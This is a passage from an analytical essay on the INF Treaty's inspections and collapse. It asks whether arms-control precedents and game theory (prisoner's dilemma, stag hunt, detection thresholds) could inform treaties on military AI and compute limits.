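Each side had 18 months to destroy its shorter-range missiles and three years to destroy the others, along with their launchers. Neither could produce or flight-test such missiles again. Before destroying a missile, its owner could remove the nuclear warhead and keep it.

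The cuts were very unequal. When they signed, the two governments exchanged these totals, correct as of 1 November 1987:

| Missiles | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate-range, deployed | 429 | 470 |
| Intermediate-range, not deployed | 260 | 356 |
| Shorter-range, deployed | 0 | 387 |
| Shorter-range, not deployed | 170 | 539 |
| Total | 859 | 1,752 |

By June 1988 the updated lists included 846 American and 1,846 Soviet missiles, the same numbers that the US On-Site Inspection Agency counts as destroyed. The difference in warheads was even larger. The treaty counted three warheads for every SS-20, so the 654 SS-20s alone could carry 1,962, more than twice as many as all the American missiles together.

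### How each side checked the other

Inspectors started from lists that the United States and the Soviet Union had exchanged. For every missile site, each government gave the other the coordinates, a diagram and the number of missiles and launchers. It also gave the length, diameter and weight of each type. Both governments updated the data every six months and reported missile movements through special communication centres in Washington and Moscow. The Soviet Union listed 130 sites and the United States listed 31, some of them in allied countries that had to let Soviet inspectors in.

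To check the lists, teams of up to ten visited every listed site that the treaty opened to baseline inspections during July and August 1988. Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, the American inspection agency's official 1993 history, follows the first American team, which landed in Moscow on the morning of 1 July. After a compulsory wait of at least four hours, its leader named an SS-20 base at Rechitsa, in what is now Belarus, and the Soviet escorts had nine hours to get the team there. The inspectors could stay for 24 hours but finished in about eight. The leaders of the inspectors and the escorts both signed the report.

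Short-notice inspections followed the same nine-hour rule and continued after the missiles were gone. Each country could carry out 20 a year for the first three years, 15 a year for the next five and ten a year for the last five, or 185 in all. The host did not know which site the inspectors would choose until they had landed. The inspectors used simple equipment, mostly tape measures, scales and Polaroid cameras. If something looked wrong, the host's escorts took a photograph, and each side kept a copy.

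Inspectors could visit only listed sites. Both sides relied on satellites to find missiles anywhere else, and the treaty forbade them to interfere with the satellites or hide missiles from them. This left a gap. In 1990 East Germany revealed that it had SS-23s, a Soviet type banned by the treaty. The Soviet lists had not included these missiles. Moscow said it had transferred them before the treaty and no longer owned them.

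The destruction of the missiles was the easiest part to check, because inspectors watched it. Crews burned or blew up the rocket stages of ballistic missiles and cut cruise missiles in half lengthwise. The treaty also let each side destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them in the first six months. The United States destroyed its last missiles in late April and early May 1991, and the Soviet Union destroyed its last SS-20 on 11 May, less than three weeks before the deadline.

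The production ban needed permanent monitoring because of a Soviet factory at Votkinsk. The factory had assembled the banned SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, whose range of 10,500 km put it outside the treaty. The two missiles had similar-looking first stages and canisters, so an SS-20 could have left the factory in an SS-25's canister.

Up to 30 Americans lived outside the gates at Votkinsk and watched the exits day and night. They could not enter the factory, but they could measure any vehicle or railway wagon big enough to hold a banned missile. An X-ray machine called CargoScan then showed them the missile's second stage, which was 2.87 metres long on an SS-20 and 3.07 metres on an SS-25. Eight times a year, they could also have a canister opened.

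Soviet inspectors had similar rights at Magna, Utah, outside a plant that had made rocket motors for the Pershing II. The United States had no factory quite like Votkinsk, so it offered Magna for reciprocity. In an average week, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left the privately run plant, and Soviet inspectors could monitor all those leaving.

The arrangement at Votkinsk nearly broke down in March 1990. Soviet officials had not yet accepted that CargoScan was ready and would not let the Americans scan a wagon that left the factory on 1 March. The wagon sat in the American compound for eight days. The Soviets then removed it and sent out two more missiles without scans, though they let inspectors look inside the first canister. Secretary of State James Baker protested to the Soviet foreign minister. Experts from both countries spent five days at the factory agreeing on procedures, and the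 scanner was working by the end of the month.

Inspectors also had to distinguish SS-25s from SS-20s in the field. The Soviet Union was moving SS-25s into former SS-20 bases, where the missiles sat in sealed canisters and inspectors had no X-ray machine. The SS-25 had one warhead and the SS-20 had three. Nuclear warheads give off neutrons, which pass through a canister's walls, so three warheads produce a different neutron pattern from one.

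American inspectors took reference measurements at one base of each kind in the summer of 1989. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, an online copy of part of Harahan's history, describes the later procedure. Inspectors compared each canister with the reference data, and a reading within 50% passed. If the reference value was ten neutrons a second, for example, any reading from five to 15 passed. The hosts had to open any canister that failed, and the inspectors could also pick one at random to look inside. This method let inspectors check what the treaty required without learning much about how the warhead worked.

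### Why a ban was easier to check than a cap

The Reykjavik formula would have been much harder to verify than the final treaty. A limit of 100 warheads would have let the Soviet Union keep 33 SS-20s in Asia, along with their crews and repair workshops. A satellite picture of an SS-20 on a Siberian road would not have proved a violation, because the missile might have been one of the 33. To prove one, the United States would have had to find 34 missiles at about the same time or tell individual missiles apart.

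Under a complete ban, spotting a single missile after the deadline for destroying them proves cheating, whereas under a cap the cheater can say that the missile was a legal one. Suppose a government hides 20 missiles, and its rival has a 5% chance of spotting any particular one in a year. If the chances are independent, the rival has a 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%, chance of spotting at least one that year.

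A ban also stops the activities that keep a weapon useful. Crews can't practise openly, engineers can't flight-test replacements, and factory managers can't explain why they are making parts. A hidden stock may still exist, but its owner will trust it less each year.

The treaty on long-range weapons, START, shows how much more work a cap could involve. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act* for 1990 and 1991 cited an estimate that about 2,500 Soviet locations might need inspection under START, compared with 120 under the INF Treaty. The cap explains only part of the difference, since START also covered bombers and submarines.

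The INF Treaty's ban was incomplete because it left similar weapons legal. Inspectors needed the X-ray machine at Votkinsk only because the SS-25 was still allowed, and the exemption for missiles at sea later made it harder to judge whether a new Russian cruise missile violated the treaty.

### The 9M729 and the end of the treaty

Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, but the ban itself had no end date. American officials say Russia first tested a forbidden cruise missile in 2008. The United States raised the matter with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of breaking the treaty in 2014. Ford (2025), in *The INF Treaty’s Two Ghosts*, recalls that Russia denied having any such missile until he revealed its Russian name, 9M729, in November 2017. Ford was then a White House official and later an assistant secretary of state. Russia then admitted the 9M729 existed but said its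 range was too short to break the treaty. It later gave the range as 480 km.

The treaty's exemption for missiles at sea made the dispute hard to settle from outside, because it let a country test a naval missile from a fixed launcher on land. In 2018 Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, said that Russia had fired the 9M729 well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher and then fired the same missile less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each test could look legal by itself, but if Coats was right, together they gave Russia a banned weapon, because the treaty counted a cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly on a full tank.

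Russia made its own accusations, and the main one concerned American missile defence sites in Romania and Poland. These sites used a type of launcher that could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles from ships. The United States replied that the land-based launchers lacked the equipment to fire them. In August 2019, about two weeks after the treaty ended, the United States fired a ground-launched cruise missile from a launcher of the same family. The test showed that Russia's concern had some basis, but not that the sites in Europe had ever broken the treaty.

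The American charge was more serious because it concerned missiles that Russia had actually deployed. Russia also weakened its case by changing its story. But much of the evidence is still secret, and Ford writes that France and Germany were long reluctant to accept the charge, partly because they didn't want the treaty to collapse. All the NATO foreign ministers endorsed the charge in December 2018.

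China's missiles gave the United States another reason to leave the treaty. Kühn (2019), in *The End of the INF Treaty*, notes that 90% of China's missile arsenal would have violated the treaty if China had belonged to it. In 2007 the United States and Russia jointly called for talks on making the ban global, but the proposal failed. A global ban would have required China to scrap most of its missiles while the two larger nuclear powers kept their long-range weapons.

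The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019 and gave the required six months' notice, so the treaty ended on 2 August. Kühn expected Asian allies, including the Philippines, to be reluctant to host new American missiles. Yet in 2024 the Philippines accepted a launcher that can fire Tomahawks, and Washington announced plans to send ground-launched missiles to Germany. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro, and in August 2025 it dropped its promise not to deploy such missiles first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) notes that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

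### Why did the two sides agree in 1987?

Ford credits the American deployment, arguing that Moscow had no reason to give up the SS-20 until NATO put its own missiles in Europe. The record partly supports him. The Soviet Union rejected the zero option in 1981, when the United States had no comparable missiles in Europe, and accepted a broader version in 1987, when the United States had 429 there. Removing the Pershing II made the Soviet Union more secure.

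But the Soviet Union first responded to the deployment by walking out of the talks, and it made its biggest concessions only after Gorbachev took over. Pressure also does not explain some of those concessions well. Gorbachev gave up 387 deployed shorter-range missiles when the United States had none deployed, although West Germany's promise gave him something in return.

Gorbachev's views explain the timing better. He believed security depended partly on making other countries feel safe, which few earlier Soviet leaders would have accepted. He also allowed foreign officers into missile bases that the Soviet state had always kept secret. His decision to stop linking the treaty to missile defence had support at home too. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, recently returned from internal exile, had argued publicly for it two weeks earlier. Sakharov thought the Soviet Union could overcome an American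 missile shield fairly cheaply, and so saw no need to delay other agreements over it.

Economic strain is a weaker explanation. The Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media links Gorbachev's later cuts in the armed forces to an economy that could no longer support them. But the economy was already in trouble before 1985, and scrapping missiles the country had already paid for does not save much. Hard times probably made Gorbachev want to end the wider competition with the West, but they don't explain why he started with these missiles or accepted such unequal cuts.

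Public protest mattered mostly at the beginning. Hundreds of thousands of people marched against the missiles in Bonn and other western European cities. The protests helped keep governments committed to negotiation and made an offer of zero missiles more attractive than a smaller build-up. They did not stop deployment in West Germany, Britain or Italy, although the treaty's data show that the Dutch base at Woensdrecht still had no missiles in November 1987. Protest may also have delayed a deal, because Soviet leaders had less reason to make concessions while they hoped that European voters would block the missiles.

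The American deployment and Gorbachev were probably both necessary for the treaty. Without the American missiles, Gorbachev would have had little to gain from a treaty under which the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States did. A more conventional Soviet leader might have responded to the deployment by building more missiles.

The United States tried to use this kind of pressure again in 2017, when it began research on a new ground-launched missile and offered to stop if Russia gave up the 9M729. Russia kept deploying it. The comparison is imperfect because a research programme is a much weaker bargaining chip than 429 deployed missiles. Russia's leaders were also much less interested than Gorbachev in better relations with the West.

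## How far does the missile treaty fit AI weapons?

The INF Treaty banned a class of missiles that inspectors could measure and count. Anyone who wants a similar treaty on AI must first say what it would ban, and there are at least four serious candidates.

### Four things a treaty could restrict

- A launch rule would forbid governments to let AI decide on the use of nuclear weapons. A person would have to make the decision, though AI could still help to interpret radar warnings.
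- An anti-personnel ban would cover autonomous weapons that select and attack people. Systems that shoot down incoming missiles would stay legal.
- A swarm ban would cover large groups of armed drones that share information and divide up targets among themselves without human help.
- A training limit would forbid anyone to train an AI model with more than a set amount of compute.

Governments may already be discussing something like the launch rule. The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relays a South China Morning Post report that Russia was talking to China and the United States about a mutual commitment to restrict AI in nuclear arsenals.

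The anti-personnel ban is hard to word because weapons that target tanks also kill their crews. The treaty would have to define an anti-personnel weapon by what its sensors search for, such as a human shape, rather than by who dies. The swarm ban needs a limit on the number of drones, and any limit would be arbitrary. If it were 1,000, an army could evade it by flying two groups of 900 and linking them by radio once the fighting started.

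Detailed drafts of a training limit already exist. Miotti proposed an early one in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps in training) and require approval for runs above 10^22. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and aim to prevent superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) rather than to limit weapons. They estimate that DeepSeek's R1 model took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, so their treaty would forbid companies to repeat a run that DeepSeek had finished by January 2025. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, notes that they generally set lower thresholds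 than existing legislation.

### Comparing them with the 1987 treaty

| Feature | INF missiles | Launch rule | Anti-personnel ban | Swarm ban | Training limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countable object | Missiles and launchers | None | Weapons, but not their autonomy | Drones, but not their coordination | Chips |
| Clear boundary | Range of 500 to 5,500 km | Fairly clear | Blurred | Arbitrary | Clear number, unclear danger |
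| Few parties | Two | Nine nuclear-armed states | Dozens | A growing number | Mainly two for now |
| State ownership | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| Little civilian value | Yes | Yes | True of the weapon, not its parts | True of the weapon, not its parts | No |
| Slow technical change | Fairly slow | Slow for launch systems, fast for AI | Fast | Fast | Very fast |

The launch rule comes closest to fitting the missile treaty's model. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that governments own all the nuclear weapons and guard them closely, whereas private industry has a much bigger say in AI. Software that fires missiles also has no civilian use. But INF inspections depended on visible differences, and a missile looks the same whether a person or a machine can order its launch. Lamberth and Scharre think an adversary probably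 couldn't observe limits on AI in nuclear command and control at all.

A training limit is nearly the opposite case. Chips are physical, expensive and hard to make. Scher and colleagues would allow clusters of chips outside monitored buildings only if they were no more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Those 16 chips can perform at most about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need two years at full speed to reach 10^24 operations.

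However, companies own most of those chips and use them for ordinary business. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, write that frontier AI laboratories can alter global security faster than states and international organisations can design regulations. The threshold would also become outdated, whereas a range of 500 km meant the same thing in 2019 as in 1987. Lamberth and Scharre report that the compute needed for a given level of performance in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2021. If other models improve at that rate, after three years (four halvings) a run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what once took 1.6 × 10^25.

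The anti-personnel ban is the worst fit. Many countries can build small armed drones, and the only difference between a legal drone and a banned one might be software that soldiers install after inspectors leave. The swarm ban has the same problem, though launching a thousand drones at once is hard to hide.

Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that the two superpowers could agree to the INF Treaty because each was confident that it could recognise the other's banned missiles. He applies the same standard to AI, rating how easily an outsider could tell military from civilian use. Algorithms score very low, compute low to medium, and weapons hardware high. He therefore prefers limits on weapons to limits on models.

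Lamberth and Scharre suggest a way to do that. If states fear swarms of small anti-personnel drones, they could ban all small armed drones, regardless of how much AI the drones use. The INF Treaty similarly banned conventional missiles along with nuclear ones. But the broader ban is easier to check only because it makes armies give up more weapons. Ukraine relies on such drones, most of them flown by human pilots, and would be foolish to give them up while Russia is attacking.

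### Scharre and Lamberth's criteria

The feature table gives every row equal weight, which history does not support. In a 2022 study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Scharre and Lamberth tried to work out which factors have made weapons limits succeed or fail, from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties.

They separate whether states want a limit from whether states can make it work. The first depends on a weapon's military value weighed against its "perceived horribleness", which includes cruel injuries, danger to civilians, and threats to stability or the political order. The second depends on four conditions: a clear limit, armed forces able to comply with it, some way to see whether others are complying, and a small number of states whose agreement is necessary.

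Gas and nuclear weapons show how much a weapon's military value affects whether states will give it up. Nuclear weapons cause far more suffering than gas, yet nine states have kept them while most states have given up gas. Scharre and Lamberth think gas has some military use, since it forces the enemy to fight in masks, but not enough to outweigh the horror and the risk of retaliation.

The bombing of cities in the Second World War shows why armed forces must be able to obey a rule. Britain and Germany both held back at first. Then German bombers hit central London by mistake in August 1940, Britain bombed Berlin, and the restraint ended. A ban on anti-personnel AI weapons could fail in the same way, because a drone meant to hunt vehicles might attack a farmer on a tractor.

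Clear and complete bans have generally lasted better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. For new technology, Scharre and Lamberth favour rules based on purpose over rules based on technical details. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers forbids lasers designed to blind people permanently and sets no limit on their power, so better lasers have not made it obsolete. This suggests that the launch rule, which concerns who makes a decision, is more likely to last than a training limit based on a number.

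The launch rule does well on nearly all of these criteria. It is simple, it needs few parties, and a government can obey it by keeping people in charge of launch decisions, as they already are. Most leaders also have little desire to let a machine start a nuclear war. A government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack may be an exception. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system that could pass the launch decision to a few officers in a bunker if the leadership was dead.

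Verification is still a problem. Many limits have held without inspectors because each side expected the other to answer a violation in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which found that violations by one side almost always led to violations by the other. But a rival can't respond to a violation it doesn't detect, so the launch rule would have to rely mainly on each government's wish to keep control of its weapons.

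The criteria explain the past better than they predict the future. In hindsight, people can too easily conclude that a weapon had little value because armies gave it up. A weapon's value can also change quickly. In 2015, most armies would have lost very little by accepting a ban on small armed drones.

### Would another treaty be a better model?

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 resembles a limit on AI training because it restricted large, expensive objects that few countries could build. It set a ratio for battleship tonnage of 5 each for Britain and the United States, 3 for Japan, and about 1.75 each for France and Italy. It also listed by name the ships each navy had to scrap. The treaty had no inspectors, and CNAS suggests this may be because governments assumed they would notice anyone building a battleship.

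Navies got around the treaty by building cruisers. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a country could have, so countries competed by building cruisers of exactly that size. A second treaty capped cruiser fleets in 1930. Japan, which had always resented its smaller share, gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw and was free of the limits by the end of 1936. It later replaced the 6-inch guns on its *Mogami*-class cruisers with 8-inch ones.

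AI companies would probably respond to a cap on training runs in the same way, by working harder on algorithms and on post-training, the further training of a finished model. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, addresses this with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training and restrictions on research. Ratios between countries would be awkward too. Japan was unhappy with three-fifths of the American tonnage, and a ratio based on current chip production would give China far less than that.

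The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had to deal with dual use, because equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax. The treaty therefore bans biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system for the treaty.

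An anti-personnel ban without inspections could easily be broken in the same way, with the forbidden software hidden in an ordinary drone company. The biological treaty has had some value, since no government is known to have used biological weapons on a large scale in war since 1972. But germs are slow, unpredictable and dangerous to the army that releases them, whereas self-guided drones already work well enough for armies to want more of them.

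The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, handles dual use much better because its inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants. It sorts chemicals by their danger and their civilian uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but is also a direct ingredient of mustard gas. Plants that handle more than one tonne a year must declare it, and those that handle more than ten are open to routine inspection. Scher and colleagues' two compute thresholds work similarly, with closer scrutiny of larger amounts.

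The chemical treaty also shows that a fairly small staff can cover a lot of industry. AMC Insights (2026) contrasts the 30 Americans who watched one Soviet missile factory with the roughly 100 international inspectors who enforce the chemical treaty. By 2023 inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all declared stockpiles, though Syria went on using chemical weapons after joining in 2013. The chemical treaty is a better precedent for a training limit than the INF Treaty. The main difference is that chemical companies accepted inspections to go on selling nearly everything they made, while AI companies would also have to stop training their best products.

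The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, also from 1972, allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two missile defence sites each, with 100 interceptors at each site. They cut this to one site each in 1974. Each feared that a rival with a good defence might be tempted to strike first. A large radar could either warn of an attack or guide interceptors, so the treaty required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of the country and face outwards, where they would be much less useful for defence. In 1983 American satellites spotted a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, hundreds of kilometres inland. The Soviet government admitted in 1989 that the radar broke the treaty.

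That rule on radars may be the most useful idea in any of these treaties for AI, because it regulated a visible feature instead of an invisible purpose. A swarm ban could take the same approach by restricting vehicles that can launch hundreds of armed drones at once, whatever software the drones carry. However, an army could still launch the drones from ordinary lorries.

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and still disagrees with Russia about missile defence. In *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, Péczeli (2024) notes that President Putin has repeatedly made binding limits on missile defence a condition for further nuclear cuts. She doubts the United States would accept a cap on interceptors, but thinks the two countries could exchange ten-year deployment plans and promise not to change them without long notice. She is less hopeful about formal treaties on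 AI, which inspectors can't count, and prefers political commitments such as a promise not to launch cyberattacks on nuclear command systems.

### Agreements without inspectors and the end of New START

The INF Treaty's inspections were unusual. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by type of oversight. In the strictest group, an independent body could verify compliance. In others, states reported on themselves or could only raise concerns. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, had no oversight at all. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

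These figures come from a two-day research sprint at Uppsala University in April 2026, so they are only a rough guide. The article also switches between 40% of agreements and 40% of "all regulated weapons", which are different measures. A simple count gives a minor regional pact as much weight as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The decline after the 1990s may partly reflect success, since treaties had by then covered many of the weapons that were easiest to inspect.

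An agreement can also last without inspectors. The Rush–Bagot agreement of 1817, which limits warships on the Great Lakes, has lasted more than two centuries without any. Wan and colleagues think verified treaties need "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability". The INF Treaty supports the part about vulnerability, but the two sides wanted X-ray machines and resident inspectors largely because they did not trust each other.

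The recent decline is real. In September 2025, with New START due to expire on 5 February 2026, Russia offered to keep to the treaty's main limits on long-range nuclear weapons for another year, without verification. In *The Aftermath*, the Federation of American Scientists says President Trump told a reporter the offer "sounds like a good idea to me" but apparently never replied to it. Liang (2026) reports in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that the United States wants a new agreement instead.

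Prospects for a nuclear arms treaty among the United States, Russia and China looked poor in November. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the three countries' leaders met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks. Within days, Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds yet for early three-way disarmament talks, according to *Рябков* (2026), from the Russian state outlet RT. The United States and Russia had half a century of practice at counting each other's missiles, but China has never accepted a treaty limit on the size of its nuclear arsenal, so an AI treaty with China would have much less to build on.

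### Is the nuclear comparison useful or misleading?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, make the harshest case against the comparison. They call it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap. AI is a general capability, and countries compete for the chips, factories, engineers and electricity behind it. The same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, and an inspector would see no change in between. (They disclose that Claude largely wrote the part of the article that contains this argument, which does at least support the claim that models are versatile.)

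They also warn that arms control can spread the technology it is meant to contain. President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, proposed in 1953, shared nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, but some of the knowledge and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes.

Their argument works well against a treaty on AI in general and fairly well against a training limit. It is weak against the launch rule, which doesn't restrict what a model can do or who may own one. Dodge and Hochberg also say that computing time does not lend itself to inspections or ceilings, yet they recommend controlling chipmaking tools to slow a rival down. They admit that those controls don't stop everything. But if chips are scarce enough to keep from China, inspectors could probably count them.

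*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use the comparison and offers the best defence of it. Hatz accepts most of the differences that critics list, but argues that writers seldom need the two technologies to be alike. They borrow concepts such as deterrence, look for mistakes to avoid, and use bold proposals from the 1940s to widen the range of ideas that governments will discuss.

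One such mistake was the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to make the American lead permanent. China could see a limit on AI training the same way if it took effect while American companies were ahead. Fujimoto and Benz add that nuclear arms control is the longest record of hostile superpowers learning to check on each other.

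Hatz is right that an imperfect comparison can teach something. But if the comparison is useful even where it doesn't fit, its usefulness isn't evidence that an INF-style treaty would work for AI, which is what many people who cite the treaty want to show.

An article in War on the Rocks is more careful, calling the analogy "methodological, not strategic". Negotiators can reuse the questions that earlier treaties had to answer about what each side must observe, what secrets that would expose, and whether each side would detect cheating in time to respond. By 1987, Washington and Moscow also each wanted the other's missiles gone badly enough to give up their own. But negotiators can't borrow that motive, because verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists".

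## Would rival states gain from limiting military AI?

A government gains from a limit on weapons if its rival's restraint is worth more to it than the freedom it gives up. Even then, it might do better by signing the treaty and cheating. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps separate the question of whether a limit benefits a government from the problem of cheating.

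### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose countries A and B must each decide whether to limit a weapon or build it. In each pair of numbers in the table, the first is the outcome's value to A and the second is its value to B.

| | B limits | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A limits | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A builds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each choose whether to build or limit an AI weapon, and their payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. If B limits the weapon, A gets 5 by building it and 3 by limiting it. If B builds it, A gets 1 by building and 0 by limiting. A therefore does better by building whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both build and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both limited the weapon.

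*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, applies this game to autonomous weapons. In its example, a mid-sized state already flies prototype drones that can kill without human confirmation. A limit both sides could verify would keep rough parity and make accidental escalation less likely, but the state's defence minister would most like to speed up while the rival holds back. The scenario is invented, and real ministers may rank the outcomes differently.

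The stag hunt is named after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a hare alone. Changing one payoff in the first table turns the game there into a stag hunt. Suppose building the weapon alone is worth only 2, perhaps because the weapon also endangers its owner.

| | B limits | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A limits | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A builds | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by making the same choice as B. It is stable for both countries to limit or for both to build, because neither gains by changing its choice alone. If A thinks B will limit with probability *q*, limiting is worth 3*q* to A and building is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*). A should therefore limit if it thinks B is at least 50% likely to limit.

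A treaty has to do more in a prisoner's dilemma than in a stag hunt. In a prisoner's dilemma, even a country that is certain its rival will comply does best by cheating, so the treaty has to make cheating less profitable, usually through inspections and penalties. In a stag hunt, each side wants to keep the deal as long as the other does, so the treaty mainly has to reassure each side that the other will comply. Hotlines and visible gestures of restraint may help a lot with this.

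Boris Babic and Brian Wong, writing in Fortune (2026), think competition over AI is more like a stag hunt than a race. Part of the "stag", the reward for cooperating, is avoiding mistakes such as an escalation that starts because one side overestimates the other. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. But no government can choose mutual restraint by itself. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, gives a better condition, that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

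### How likely does detection have to be?

In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, keeping the deal is worth 3 and undetected cheating is worth 5. Detected cheating is worth 1, because the rival starts building too. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth 1 × *p* + 5 × (1 − *p*) on average, or 5 − 4*p*. That falls to 3 when *p* is 0.5, so a state complies only if the chance of detection is at least 50%.

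Suppose the government believes that undetected cheating would bring a decisive lead worth 20. Cheating is then worth 20 − 19*p*, and the chance of detection has to be at least 17/19, or about 89%, to deter it.

| Value of undetected cheating | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 78% |
| 20 | 89% |
| 100 | 98% |

Even if a permanent lead in AI is unlikely, a government that expects one will be very tempted to cheat on a treaty and will suspect its rival of the same temptation. This makes any treaty harder to keep.

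The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies similar reasoning to a pause in frontier AI. In Gan's main example, compliance is worth 2.5, successful cheating 3.2 and detected cheating 1.0. Because successful cheating is worth only slightly more than compliance, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter it. But a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so few defence ministers would be satisfied with that level of detection.

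Detection also has to come early enough for the other side to respond. Gan assumes that the two countries keep adding compute during the pause, so a follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to catch up if it started at the beginning of the pause, but only 5.7 months if it started two years in. As the time to respond shrinks, monitoring has to become more intense and more expensive. In Gan's example, the deal stops being worth the cost after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out a deal from the start. Gan stresses that some of these payoffs aren't based on evidence, so the dates illustrate the mechanism and don't predict how long a real pause would last.

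States can cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other again. A state tempted to cheat on a drone treaty this year will face the same rival next year, and may comply for fear of losing future cooperation. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) point out in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, that this works less well for artificial general intelligence (AGI) because the game they model ends once somebody builds it. A government that expects to win everything by building AGI has little reason to fear later punishment.

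Negotiators could also try to reduce what a state gains by cheating. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing possible agreements by how much a state would improve its chance of winning the race if it defected first.

### When shared danger makes restraint worthwhile

The RAND study shows how a prisoner's dilemma can turn into something close to a stag hunt. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace of work on AGI. The first to succeed gets a payoff *A* and the other gets a smaller payoff *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country has a chance *x*, less than half, of coming first. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by *c* because of the added risk of accidents, misuse or war.

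Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*, so its expected gain is (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*). If that gain is larger than the shared loss *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is larger, each prefers the normal pace as long as the other keeps to it. If *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25, for example, the gain is 0.25 × 8, or 2. The countries would then still race if *c* were 1, but might not if it were 3.

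Even when the harm is set at 3, a country does better by accelerating once its rival has done so, because the danger already exists and going slowly would only reduce the country's chance of winning. People who fear a technology can therefore end up building it as fast as possible.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence should be treated as a stag hunt. It starts from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear power, China and Russia would have good reason to attack American data centres before it was finished. Losing control of such a system would also threaten the country that built it. Even if that country kept control, a few people within it would gain enormous power. The paper concludes that a rational state should prefer that nobody races.

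This is a good reply to someone who accepts those assumptions, but it is less persuasive to a government that trusts its own engineers to control the system and thinks defeat by its rival would be worse than the remaining risk. The RAND model likewise assumes that both countries see the same dangers, and a treaty may fail because only one country sees them.

### Do treaties need parity?

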